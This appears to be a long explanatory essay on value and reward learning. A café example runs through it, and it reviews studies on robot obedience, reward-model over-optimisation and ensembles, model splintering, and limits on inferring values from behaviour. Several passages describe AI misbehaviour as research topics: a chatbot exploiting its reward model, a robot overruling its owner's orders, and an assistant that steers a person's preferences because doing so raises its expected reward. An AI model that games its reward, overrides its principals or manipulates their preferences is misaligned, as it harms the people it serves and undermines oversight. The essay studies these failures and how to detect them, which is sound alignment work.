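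In the final experiment, 12 new participants corrected the robot in four tasks. In two of these, the robot could represent the feature that participants had to correct (the cup's height in one and its angle in the other). In the remaining two, it couldn't. Each participant worked with a robot that estimated $\beta$ and with one that kept it fixed. The researchers measured how far the robot's final behaviour was from the behaviour participants had to teach.

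When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly closer ($p = 0.001$), and its estimate of the goal changed less along the way ($p = 0.0025$). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly, so the check did no detectable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method ($p = 0.0046$), but they rated the two methods similarly on completing the task and understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction that it can't explain keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright.

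The study was small, and all its tasks involved moving a cup. The researchers also showed every participant the path to teach, so the experiment tested whether the robot could learn an assigned goal, not what the participants themselves wanted.

### Would the robot have obeyed its first order?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) designed a different test for missing features in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, based on how often a robot would overrule its owner. In each round, the owner gives an order, and the robot either obeys or does what it infers the owner would prefer. If the owner sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of the owner is right, a robot that occasionally disobeys can serve the owner better than one that always obeys. But a robot whose model lacks some of the features the owner cares about disobeys too often, and may do worse than if it had always obeyed.

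The test applies to robots that adopt whichever goal makes the orders so far most probable. Such a robot should disobey its first order only if no goal it can represent would make that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys every order for an initial period and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had come first. If it would have obeyed a share well below 1, some features are probably missing from its model, and it goes on obeying.

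Suppose the café offers a cheap mild dish, an expensive hot one, and a third exactly halfway between them in price and spiciness. An assistant that scores dishes by a weighted sum of those two features can never rank the middle dish above both others, because its score is always the average of theirs. If Ana orders it, perhaps because it is the only one without coriander, the assistant can't explain her choice. One such order might be a slip, but if it happens on four of the first ten days, the share of orders the assistant can explain is 0.6, and it should keep taking Ana's orders.

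Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and an initial period of ten orders. The robot with the test did better for its owner than the same robot without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The test checks each order separately, so it can't detect orders that need contradictory explanations. On the 40 days when Ana chose between two dishes, every order had some explanation, such as a taste for cheap food one day and expensive food the next. She would pass every day, although the estimate of $\beta$ would probably reveal the problem. Longer menus help, but only if the assistant has few features. With nine or more, it can usually find weights that put any one of ten dishes first, so almost every order passes. A robot that starts with strong expectations about people can't use this test, because it may have good reason to refuse a first order.

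Milli and colleagues found that irrelevant extra features make a robot more obedient and do far less harm than missing ones. They advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This is good advice for a robot whose fallback is to obey, but each added feature also makes it easier for some wrong goal to fit people's behavior.

### When a reward model's scores stop meaning anything

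A chatbot in training searches for answers that its reward model scores highly. This works only if the reward model stays accurate on those answers, which may be unlike any the raters saw. When it doesn't, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

Optimising against a reward model can produce bad answers even when the model's errors are rare. Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of a chatbot's answers perfectly, but gives its highest scores to the other 0.1%, which are all terrible. A simple way to optimise against this model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

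| Answers generated per prompt | Chance of returning a terrible answer | Distance from the original chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |
| 12,500 | over 99.9% | 8.4 |

The last column gives the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original chatbot. For best-of-$n$ sampling, researchers calculate it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The reward model would appear almost perfect in every row if tested on fresh answers from the original chatbot, because the test would not focus on the answers that the search selects. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in general, a low error in training does not guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. In this example, the error rate would have to be much smaller than $1/n$ to make a terrible answer unlikely. If one answer in a million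 were terrible, even a search over 12,500 samples would return a terrible one only 1.2% of the time.

### Disagreement as an alarm

To find where a reward model may be unreliable, designers can train an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models will tend to agree about answers like those in the training data, because the data constrain them there. On other answers they may extrapolate differently, and their disagreement is a sign that the data no longer determine the score. This disagreement differs from the spread that hidden context produces, which reflects differences between raters and remains however much data the designers collect.

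Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five models. One takes the average and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(a) = \text{mean}_i\, R_i(a) - \lambda\, \text{variance}_i\, R_i(a)$$

Here $R_i(a)$ is the score that model $i$ gives to answer $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 2, while a second answer gets 9 from one model and 1 from each of the others. The second answer has the higher average, 2.6, so a chatbot trained on averages would learn to exploit the one model that scores it highly. But its lowest score is 1, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty reduces its combined score to −2.5. Both cautious rules would choose the first answer.

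Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, to see when true quality began to fall. They also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-$n$ sampling, neither cautious rule showed any over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Final quality was about 75% higher than with a single reward model when labels were noisy, and about 30% higher when they were clean.

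Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

The cautious rules steer the chatbot away from disputed answers without stopping it or alerting anyone. To get an alarm, the designer has to choose a level of disagreement at which training halts. Some good answers will also reach that level, since the models may disagree as much about an excellent answer of a kind the raters never saw as about a terrible one.

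Variance between models' scores can also cause false alarms, because comparisons fix only the difference between two scores. One model might score a pair of answers 5 and 4, and another might score them −3 and −4. The models agree completely about the comparison, but the variance between their scores is high. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided this by adding a small term to the training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

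### Why the members can all be wrong together

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google studied why reward models disagree. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text, which developers then fine-tune on human comparisons. The five models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

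On data like their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For example, the largest ones agreed with human judgements about summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Their rankings also drifted further apart as reinforcement learning moved the chatbot away from familiar answers, so disagreement between models can serve as an alarm.

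Models with the same pretraining agreed more, and some of that agreement was false. When one model picked an answer, models with the same pretraining scored it higher than models with different pretraining did. Larger models showed the same gap. Ensembles that varied the pretraining did better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning, and both did better than single models.

Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors. Chatbots trained to be helpful overused certain answer formats. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for general quality. In one case, every model in an ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that did not respond to the user.

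A simple equation shows why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose model $i$ scores an answer as

$$R_i(a) = r(a) + s(a) + e_i(a)$$

where $r$ is the answer's true value, $s$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is an error of that model alone. The differences between the models depend only on $e_i$. If both kinds of error are typically 1 unit and independent of each other, a single model is typically off by about 1.4 units and the average of five by about 1.1. Adding more models never brings this below 1, but it can make the designer more confident in the result.

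Pretraining the models differently can keep them from sharing some errors, but not errors in the comparisons themselves, such as a bias towards agreeable answers, because every model learns from the same raters.

### Cheaper ensembles

Training and running several full-sized reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a smaller design, in which one network produces three scores through three small final layers. The paper reports that this did about as well as three separate models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. But the three scores come from almost the same network, so by Eisenstein and colleagues' reasoning they should share more mistakes than the scores of separate models.

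By December 2025, researchers were still looking for ways to get diversity in reward models without too much computation. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes its own reward model, reviews the alternatives. Improving a single model can leave its systematic biases in place. An earlier comparison found that small trainable additions throughout the network protected better against exploitation than separate final layers. Some teams averaged the parameters of several models, which made scores more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Others built one model from several specialised parts, which generally made it slower to run.

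Most of this work tries to make the score harder to exploit. That can reduce the harm from a failed precondition, but it doesn't give the designer a soundness guarantee like those in learning theory. When the models mostly agree, the designer still can't tell whether they are right or share a mistake.

### When a concept comes apart

A learner can also fail because the words or features in its goal stop referring to one thing. Suppose Ana has eaten 100 vegetarian lunches, and the café then adds noodles with lab-grown chicken. Until then, "contains no meat" and "involves no killing" described the same dishes, so either would explain her record perfectly. The new dish contains meat, but no animal was killed for it, so a learner using the first description would advise against it and one using the second would recommend it.

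The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from 2022, when he was working on the problem at the company Aligned AI. A model splinters when the features or concepts behind a goal break down, and concept extrapolation is the attempt to carry the goal over to the new situation. The change can be as small as a car in a new colour or as large as the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's. Some concepts have one obvious successor, but the idea of heat had at least two, the physicist's temperature and the sensation of feeling hot.

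Armstrong's example is an AI that learns from pictures of people. The smiling ones have "happy" written on them, and the others have "sad". The AI has no reason to separate the expression from the caption until it can edit captions. It can then produce a picture of a gloomy person labelled "happy", and its old reward doesn't determine whether that counts as a success. Armstrong's team published a benchmark in which the AI has to notice that two features no longer occur together and then produce several possible interpretations of its reward.

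A system needs more than one explanation of its training data to notice splintering. It can look for reward functions that agree on everything it has seen and flag any new case on which they disagree. Ana's assistant could keep both readings of "vegetarian" and check every new dish against each. All 100 of her orders fit both readings, so an estimate of $\beta$ would be high and give no warning.

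Almost any dataset supports a huge number of explanations. In one of Armstrong's test cases, each picture shows two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but every curve in each digit could also serve as a feature. He found that additional unlabeled pictures can narrow the choice. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the system should divide the features differently. The system can therefore learn which features no longer match before anyone tells it which of them matters.

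Armstrong also gives a mathematical version, in which a model consists of features and the probabilities of their values. When the system adopts a new model, it can translate the new probabilities into the old features and compare them with the old probabilities. The system has only added detail if they match, but has found errors in its old model if they differ. Armstrong is not sure that this is useful except as an aid to thinking. The comparison also measures changes in the system's predictions, and a small change, such as one laboratory-grown dish that hardly alters the statistics of the café's menu, can matter a great deal to a goal.

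Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that something is always new. The chain of Bitcoin transactions, for example, gets longer almost every day. An assistant could therefore consider the theory that Ana wants a high bank balance until the chain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Everything in her past fits both this theory and the ordinary one that she always wants a high balance, so a system that gave weight to every such theory would sound its alarm constantly.

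Armstrong agrees that models splinter all the time, but he would ignore a theory in which preferences reverse for no reason. He argues that if Ana planned such a change, her behaviour would probably show some trace of it. He also points out that only concepts connected to human values matter here. This seems right about the Bitcoin case, but, as Armstrong says of that example, people have to judge which differences are relevant. Without that judgement the check would raise constant false alarms, and if people judge wrongly it could miss a change that matters.

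A system may also fail to generate the right candidate explanation. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. Armstrong says the explanation that fits best is always the useless one, that high reward comes from the videos themselves. He believes that a system with a good general understanding of the world would also find the explanation involving real people without much trouble, but he hasn't proved it. If the system keeps only the best-fitting explanation, it has no alternative that could conflict with it, so it can't detect the problem.

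### Which failures stay silent

| Check | What triggers the alarm | When a failure stays silent | A common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating $\beta$ | No considered goal explains what the person did | A wrong goal explains it well | The person is clumsy, or the behavioural model is wrong |
| First-order test | The robot would often have refused a first order | Some goal explains each order taken alone | The person makes slips that no goal would justify |
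| Ensemble disagreement | Models trained on the same data give different scores | All the models share the error | A good answer is unlike the training data |
| Model splintering | Explanations that used to agree give different advice | The system lacks one of the explanations | An irrelevant feature of the world changes |

Adding goals or features has opposite effects on different checks. An assistant with a longer list of possible goals is more likely to find one that fits Ana by accident, so a check that estimates $\beta$ raises the alarm less often. But two explanations from a longer list are also more likely to disagree about a new dish, so a check for splintering raises the alarm more often. No single list length suits both checks, but a designer could give each check its own list.

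On the café's original fixed menu, Ana taps soup out of habit but likes noodles best. Her habit raises the estimate of $\beta$, which makes the wrong values look like a better fit. Suppose the assistant scales each goal so that the best and worst dishes are one unit apart. Then $\beta$ equals the gap between their fitted values, which is 2.54 for Ana's orders but would be only 1.10 if she read the menu every day. The models in an ensemble trained on her 100 lunches would almost certainly also agree that she likes soup best.

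A check for splintering would also raise no alarm while soup stayed at the top of the menu. If the assistant recorded each dish's position, the check could raise one on the first day the café moved soup, because "Ana likes soup" and "Ana likes whatever comes first" would then lead to different recommendations. If salad were now at the top, both recommendations would be wrong, since Ana wants noodles. The alarm would still be useful because it would come before the assistant placed the order.

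## Assumptions that behaviour cannot test

If the café moves soup down the menu, an assistant that records each dish's position can discover that Ana follows the order of the list. It still can't tell from her orders whether this is a mistake. She may tap the top dish because she is too rushed to look for noodles, or because on busy days she would rather not choose. To decide between these explanations, the assistant needs a normative assumption, meaning one about which parts of behaviour express values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't get such an assumption from behaviour, however much of it the learner sees.

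### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes everything between values and behaviour, such as biases, habits and slips. A learner observes only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

A learner that knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation would gain nothing from more observation, because it could already predict every action. It could only look for pairs of a planner and a reward function that would produce exactly this behaviour.

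For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Ana always picks noodles when she reads the menu and always taps the top dish when she is busy. The assistant can see her diary, so it predicts every order on every menu. Let $R$ be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ana orders in a given situation and 0 to everything else. The table compares three extreme explanations with the one most people would give.

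| Explanation | What Ana values | How she chooses | Best lunch for her on a busy day with soup on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with $R$ | Whatever she orders that day | Picks what she values most | Soup |
| Anti-rational, with $-R$ | Anything except what she orders that day | Picks what she values least | Noodles or salad |
| Indifferent | Nothing on the menu | Follows fixed habits | Any dish |
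| Common sense | Noodles | Picks noodles if she reads the menu, otherwise taps the top dish | Noodles |

All four explanations predict the same order every day, even if the café shuffles the menu, but they differ on which lunch is best for Ana. Her order is never a mistake if she is rational and always a mistake if she is anti-rational.

An assistant can't solve the problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the value an agent loses by not making the best choice. Whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret possible. Suppose an assistant must choose between two dishes, each worth between −1 and 1. Its greatest possible regret is 2, when it picks a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other rule can guarantee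 a lower limit.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the right one.

Any compatible pair reproduces the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three extreme explanations come close to this minimum because each adds only a few lines to that program. The program for the indifferent Ana lists her habits and sets every value to zero. The program for the rational Ana gives a value of 1 to whatever her habits produce and picks the action with the highest value. The program for the anti-rational Ana gives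 a value of -1 instead and picks the action with the lowest value.

The common-sense explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each mistake is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to separate each person's real valuation from the effect of the digits. Judgements about how to do this vary between cultures and individuals, and the same person may judge differently when the questions come in another order. Any answer therefore seems to add information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann present this argument as a conjecture. As evidence, though not proof, they point out that nobody has found a simple way to derive people's values from their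 behaviour.

Even without the conjecture, we can't use simplicity to choose between an explanation and its opposite. If one explanation is that Ana likes noodles most and picks the best dish whenever she reads the menu, the opposite is that she dislikes noodles most and picks the worst. A program can store dislikes and look for the lowest number about as easily as it can store likes and look for the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every explanation has an opposite of similar length if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

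Other measures of simplicity fail too. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves extreme explanations among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since each extreme explanation makes one of them trivial. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three extreme explanations, but a learner could then treat Ana as indifferent in some situations and rational in the rest.

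### The same verdict for every explanation

A check that looks only at behaviour receives the same input whichever explanation is true, so it must pass all of them or stop for all of them. Testable learning has the same limit, which is why it could certify predictions of Ana's orders but not her values.

People judge what others want every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with their theorem because people must share normative assumptions that they don't get from observation. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. A machine could use the same assumptions if someone managed to write them down, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number would be enough for data to determine the rest. Value learning is therefore still possible, but it needs some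 input from outside the record of behaviour.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

The most obvious source is what people say about their own choices. Ana could tell the assistant that her soup orders were careless. But answering a question is also behaviour, and for any values she might have, some planner would produce that answer. The assistant therefore has to assume that her considered answers express her values better than her hurried taps do. Most people would accept this assumption, but the answers can be unstable. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If Ana's answer depends on how the assistant asks, the designer must also decide which way of asking to rely on.

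Another source is how people reason, because two planners can behave identically but reason differently. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat. She stays in to see his cards. She may want to win his money and judge from the cards that he probably has the weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the stronger one. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but her action is the same. Someone who could read Alice's thought process as a program would see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner.

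That works only if the reader knows what each step in the program means, which is much harder for a brain than for code with labelled variables. For Ana, an eye tracker might show that on busy days she never looks past the first dish. The designer would still have to assume that choosing without looking at the other dishes expresses no preference. Some researchers explain many biases as good uses of limited time and brainpower, which could help a learner work backwards from a bias to a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach is extremely hard in practice and assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

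A designer can also combine data from several kinds of task. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known or someone can label it. The learner can then use how people act when their goal is known to interpret their behaviour on other tasks. The café might pay Ana €5 on some busy days if she orders the dish with the most protein. If she still taps the top dish, her taps on busy days are probably careless. This assumes that she wanted the €5 and that she makes the same kind of mistake at ordinary lunches.

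Learning how people err has proved difficult. In their survey of the problem, Skalse and Abate describe a 2019 study by Shah and colleagues that learned the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

### When the assistant has changed the behaviour

The planner problem also affects the precondition that the learning process doesn't steer Ana's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. If an assistant shows Ana pictures of soup until she orders nothing else, her orders fit two explanations equally well. She may now want soup, or she may still want noodles while the pictures override her judgement.

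Armstrong and Mindermann say that an assistant overrides someone's values if it puts them in situations where their behaviour leads to high regret. An assistant can't apply this definition until it knows the person's values. The definition also has no neutral baseline for comparison, so an assistant that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their values.

Uncertainty about values can give the assistant a reason to steer. Suppose Ana's lunches are worth 0.80 if the assistant leaves her alone. If it steers her towards a dish that is always available, her lunches are worth 0.799 by her ordinary values. But the assistant assigns a 1% probability to the theory that she values whatever she pursues after the steering, and on that theory the lunches are worth 1. The expected value of steering is 0.801, which is higher than 0.80, so the assistant steers her.

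### Different values that lead to the same choices

Even if the designer knows how Ana turns values into actions, her behaviour may fit several reward functions. This identifiability problem is milder than the planner problem.

Suppose Ana's discount factor, $\gamma$, is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. She can walk to the café and then either eat noodles or leave.

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
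|---|---|---|
| Walk to the café | 0 | 9 |
| Eat noodles there | 10 | 0 |
| Leave without eating | 0 | −10 |

Walking to the café and eating is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 with reward A and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 with reward B. Walking there and leaving is worth 0 with either reward. Ana would therefore behave the same way whether she cared about the noodles or about arriving at the café.

Researchers call this change potential shaping. It adds a term to the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$:

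$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. In the example, it assigns 10 to being in the café and 0 to being anywhere else. Entering a situation adds its number, and leaving subtracts it.

While Ana's circumstances stay the same, it doesn't matter which reward the assistant learns, because both rank all her possible plans in the same order. The difference can matter if the assistant reuses the reward for someone more impatient. At a discount rate of 0.5, walking to the café and leaving hungry is worth 4 under reward B but still worth nothing under reward A. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee that a learned reward stays correct when the discount rate or the consequences of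 actions change.

People's mistakes can reduce the ambiguity. Someone who always picks the best dish never reveals how she ranks the others, but someone who follows the exponential model picks the second-best dish more often than the third. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this randomness to identify the reward and excludes experts who behave deterministically. Skalse and Abate report in their survey that watching people in several environments can also help. Adding environments may not solve the planner problem, because in that problem the learner already knows what the person would do everywhere.

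### How wrong the learned values can be

If a behavioural model is wrong and no check detects it, the learner still returns a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is well defined but may not be the person's own.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the three most common models of behaviour still allow a good result with unlimited data. The optimality model assumes that people always choose the best action. The exponential model is the one used for Ana's lunches, except that an action's value includes what it leads to later. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that people seek reward but also prefer to keep their behaviour random. By one standard, a result is good if the learned reward has the same best plans as the true one, and by the other, it must rank all plans in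 the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best plans matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Exponential | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | A wrong weight on randomness |

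The middle row helps explain why shuffling the menu fixed the problem with Ana's assistant. With the menu shuffled, she ordered her favourite dish most often, as the condition requires.

No commonly used model tolerates a wrong discount rate under either standard. This is a serious limitation, because designers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. Even a nearly correct rate isn't guaranteed to give a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 after presuming in 2023 that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all plans identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount rate, the learned reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about the consequences of actions.

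An extreme version of the café example shows how this can happen. Ana's real discount rate is 0.90, but the assistant assumes 0.91. She can also eat a sandwich at her desk, which is worth 5. The assistant might learn a reward of 909.9 for walking to the café, −990 for eating noodles there and −1,000 for leaving without eating. This reward fits her behaviour exactly at a rate of 0.91, because the large numbers almost cancel out, but at her real rate they no longer do. The table rounds the results to whole numbers.

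| Plan | True value to Ana | Learned value at 0.91 | Learned value at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles at the café | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Sandwich at her desk | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Walk to the café and leave hungry | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a day without noodles, an assistant that planned with this reward at Ana's real rate would send her on a pointless walk instead of giving her a sandwich. A learner that preferred small numbers would avoid this mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but the designer has to make sure the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

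Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values. Suppose Ana prefers noodles to soup by only 0.02 units and follows the exponential model with $\beta = 1$. She picks noodles 50.5% of the time, and would pick them 49.5% of the time if her preference were reversed. A shift of one percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, which is the largest possible error on their scale.

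That scale reflects the order of preferences but not their strength, so the theorem can sound more alarming than it is. If Ana hardly cares which dish she gets, getting her preference backwards does her little harm. But if her choices are close to random because the app's buttons barely work, she could still care a great deal.

### A condition that keeps the error small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion but also reports a bad worst case. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a behavioural model can be almost exactly right and still lead to an error of more than half the possible range, measured by squared distance. In a version of the paper's example adapted to lunch, Ana sets the spiciness of her noodles with a slider from 0 to 1. She likes mild food but has an odd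 attraction to a tiny region at the hot end. If the assistant's only record is an order from that region, it will conclude that she loves hot food.

Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, since the bias has to affect exactly the actions in the record. They proved that the error stays bounded under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a value changes steadily in one direction, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. When the condition holds for both the person and the assumed model,

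$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the true values and $\tilde\theta$ for the learned ones. $D$ is the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. If $c$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, or a typical error of about 0.28. Halving $D$ halves this limit, so a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter guarantee.

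Hong and colleagues limit $D$ in proportion to the error in the discount rate, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's results. The difference comes mainly from the assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of values fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity behind the café example. Skalse and Abate say this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, since two functions with tiny values can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders.

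The limit can also be so loose that it would rarely guarantee anything useful. In a small grid world with five actions and rewards of up to 3, mistaking a discount rate of 0.97 for 0.98 allows a divergence of up to 500 under the formula.

Hong and colleagues' experiments give better evidence that small modelling errors can be harmless. They collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about guiding a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated its play as the true human behaviour. They then gradually shifted the learner's assumed model from near-perfect play towards that behaviour. The learner's error fell as the model improved, and small modelling errors never produced large errors in the reward. But the learner had to infer only one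 number, the position of the landing pad, whereas a person's values may involve many.

Strong log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They warn that relying on their guarantee when the condition fails could cause "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it". The condition is also hard to test, because it concerns how a person would behave if her values were different, and Ana's lunch orders reflect only the values she has. An experimenter can assign people different goals in a game, but must assume that they pursue assigned goals the same way they pursue their own.

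*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar guarantee under a different condition. If a reward close to the true one explains an expert's behaviour, the learned reward works about as well in new settings as the expert does. Behaviour can't show that this condition holds either. On the fixed menu, the reward that explains Ana's orders ranks soup first, which is far from what she values.

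### Options that the person never considered

A learner can badly misread someone's preferences just by misjudging which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice a cheaper packet on the shelf with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

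Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure how much a robot's performance suffers when it is wrong about a person's options. A simulated person showed a robot the best path she could across a grid with patches of lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The robot knew her path but was wrong about which other paths she could have shown. The researchers compared its later performance with that of a robot that knew her real options. They ran 24 simulations for each type of error.

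| The robot's assumed options | Did the person have the best option? | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some of hers and some extra | No | 2.06 |

A negative number means the error happened to help. The median loss was zero for every type, so the robot usually behaved just as well despite its mistake. But in the last row the average loss exceeded the value of the goal, and the largest loss was 24.7 points. When the person's path was worse than every alternative the robot thought she had rejected, the robot concluded that she wanted the opposite of what she did want.

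Suppose Ana values noodles at 2, soup at 1 and salad at 0. Her assistant considers these values and the reverse (noodles 0, soup 1, salad 2) equally likely. One day the café has only salad and plain bread, which is worth −1 to her in either case, and she picks salad. If the assistant thinks her options were noodles, soup and salad, this one choice raises its probability for the reversed values to 88%. If it knows her real options, the probability rises only to 57%.

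The robot can detect the error if the person chooses an option it thought impossible, and Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on safe behaviour. They suggest assuming a large set of options because this makes the worst errors less likely. But a larger set also contains more of the person's possible choices, so fewer of them will reveal an error. In their main simulations, they chose the options at random, which may not reflect what real people overlook. They also tested a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. She chose a long path through lava because she ignored a better one that avoided the lava, and the robot lost 0.67 points.

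Asking the café for its stock list would prevent the mistake about noodles, but it wouldn't show which dishes Ana noticed. Only using an eye tracker or asking her could settle that.

### Which of the seven preconditions a check can test

Behavioural checks still have some use despite the planner problem. Once a designer has chosen a behavioural model, Ana's orders can show that the model fits badly or that her preferences have probably changed. The table sorts her seven preconditions on that basis, counting a precondition as testable if a check could find evidence that it is false, even though the check may miss some failures.

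| Precondition | Testable? | What the test needs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has stable preferences | From behaviour | Contradictory orders can reveal a change, but not whether she had a good reason for it |
| Her choices track her preferences in the assumed way | Not testable as a whole | Orders can expose a wrong formula and a stock list can expose missing options, but deciding which orders are mistakes takes a normative assumption |
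| The features include what she cares about | From behaviour | Orders that no goal explains are a warning, but a missing feature that always accompanies a known one stays hidden until the menu changes |
| The data can single out her values | From behaviour | The designer can look for reward functions that fit equally well but recommend different dishes, after assuming a planner |
| Future menus resemble past ones | Only with other data | The assistant needs the new menus, and it needs new orders to find out whether her tastes have changed |
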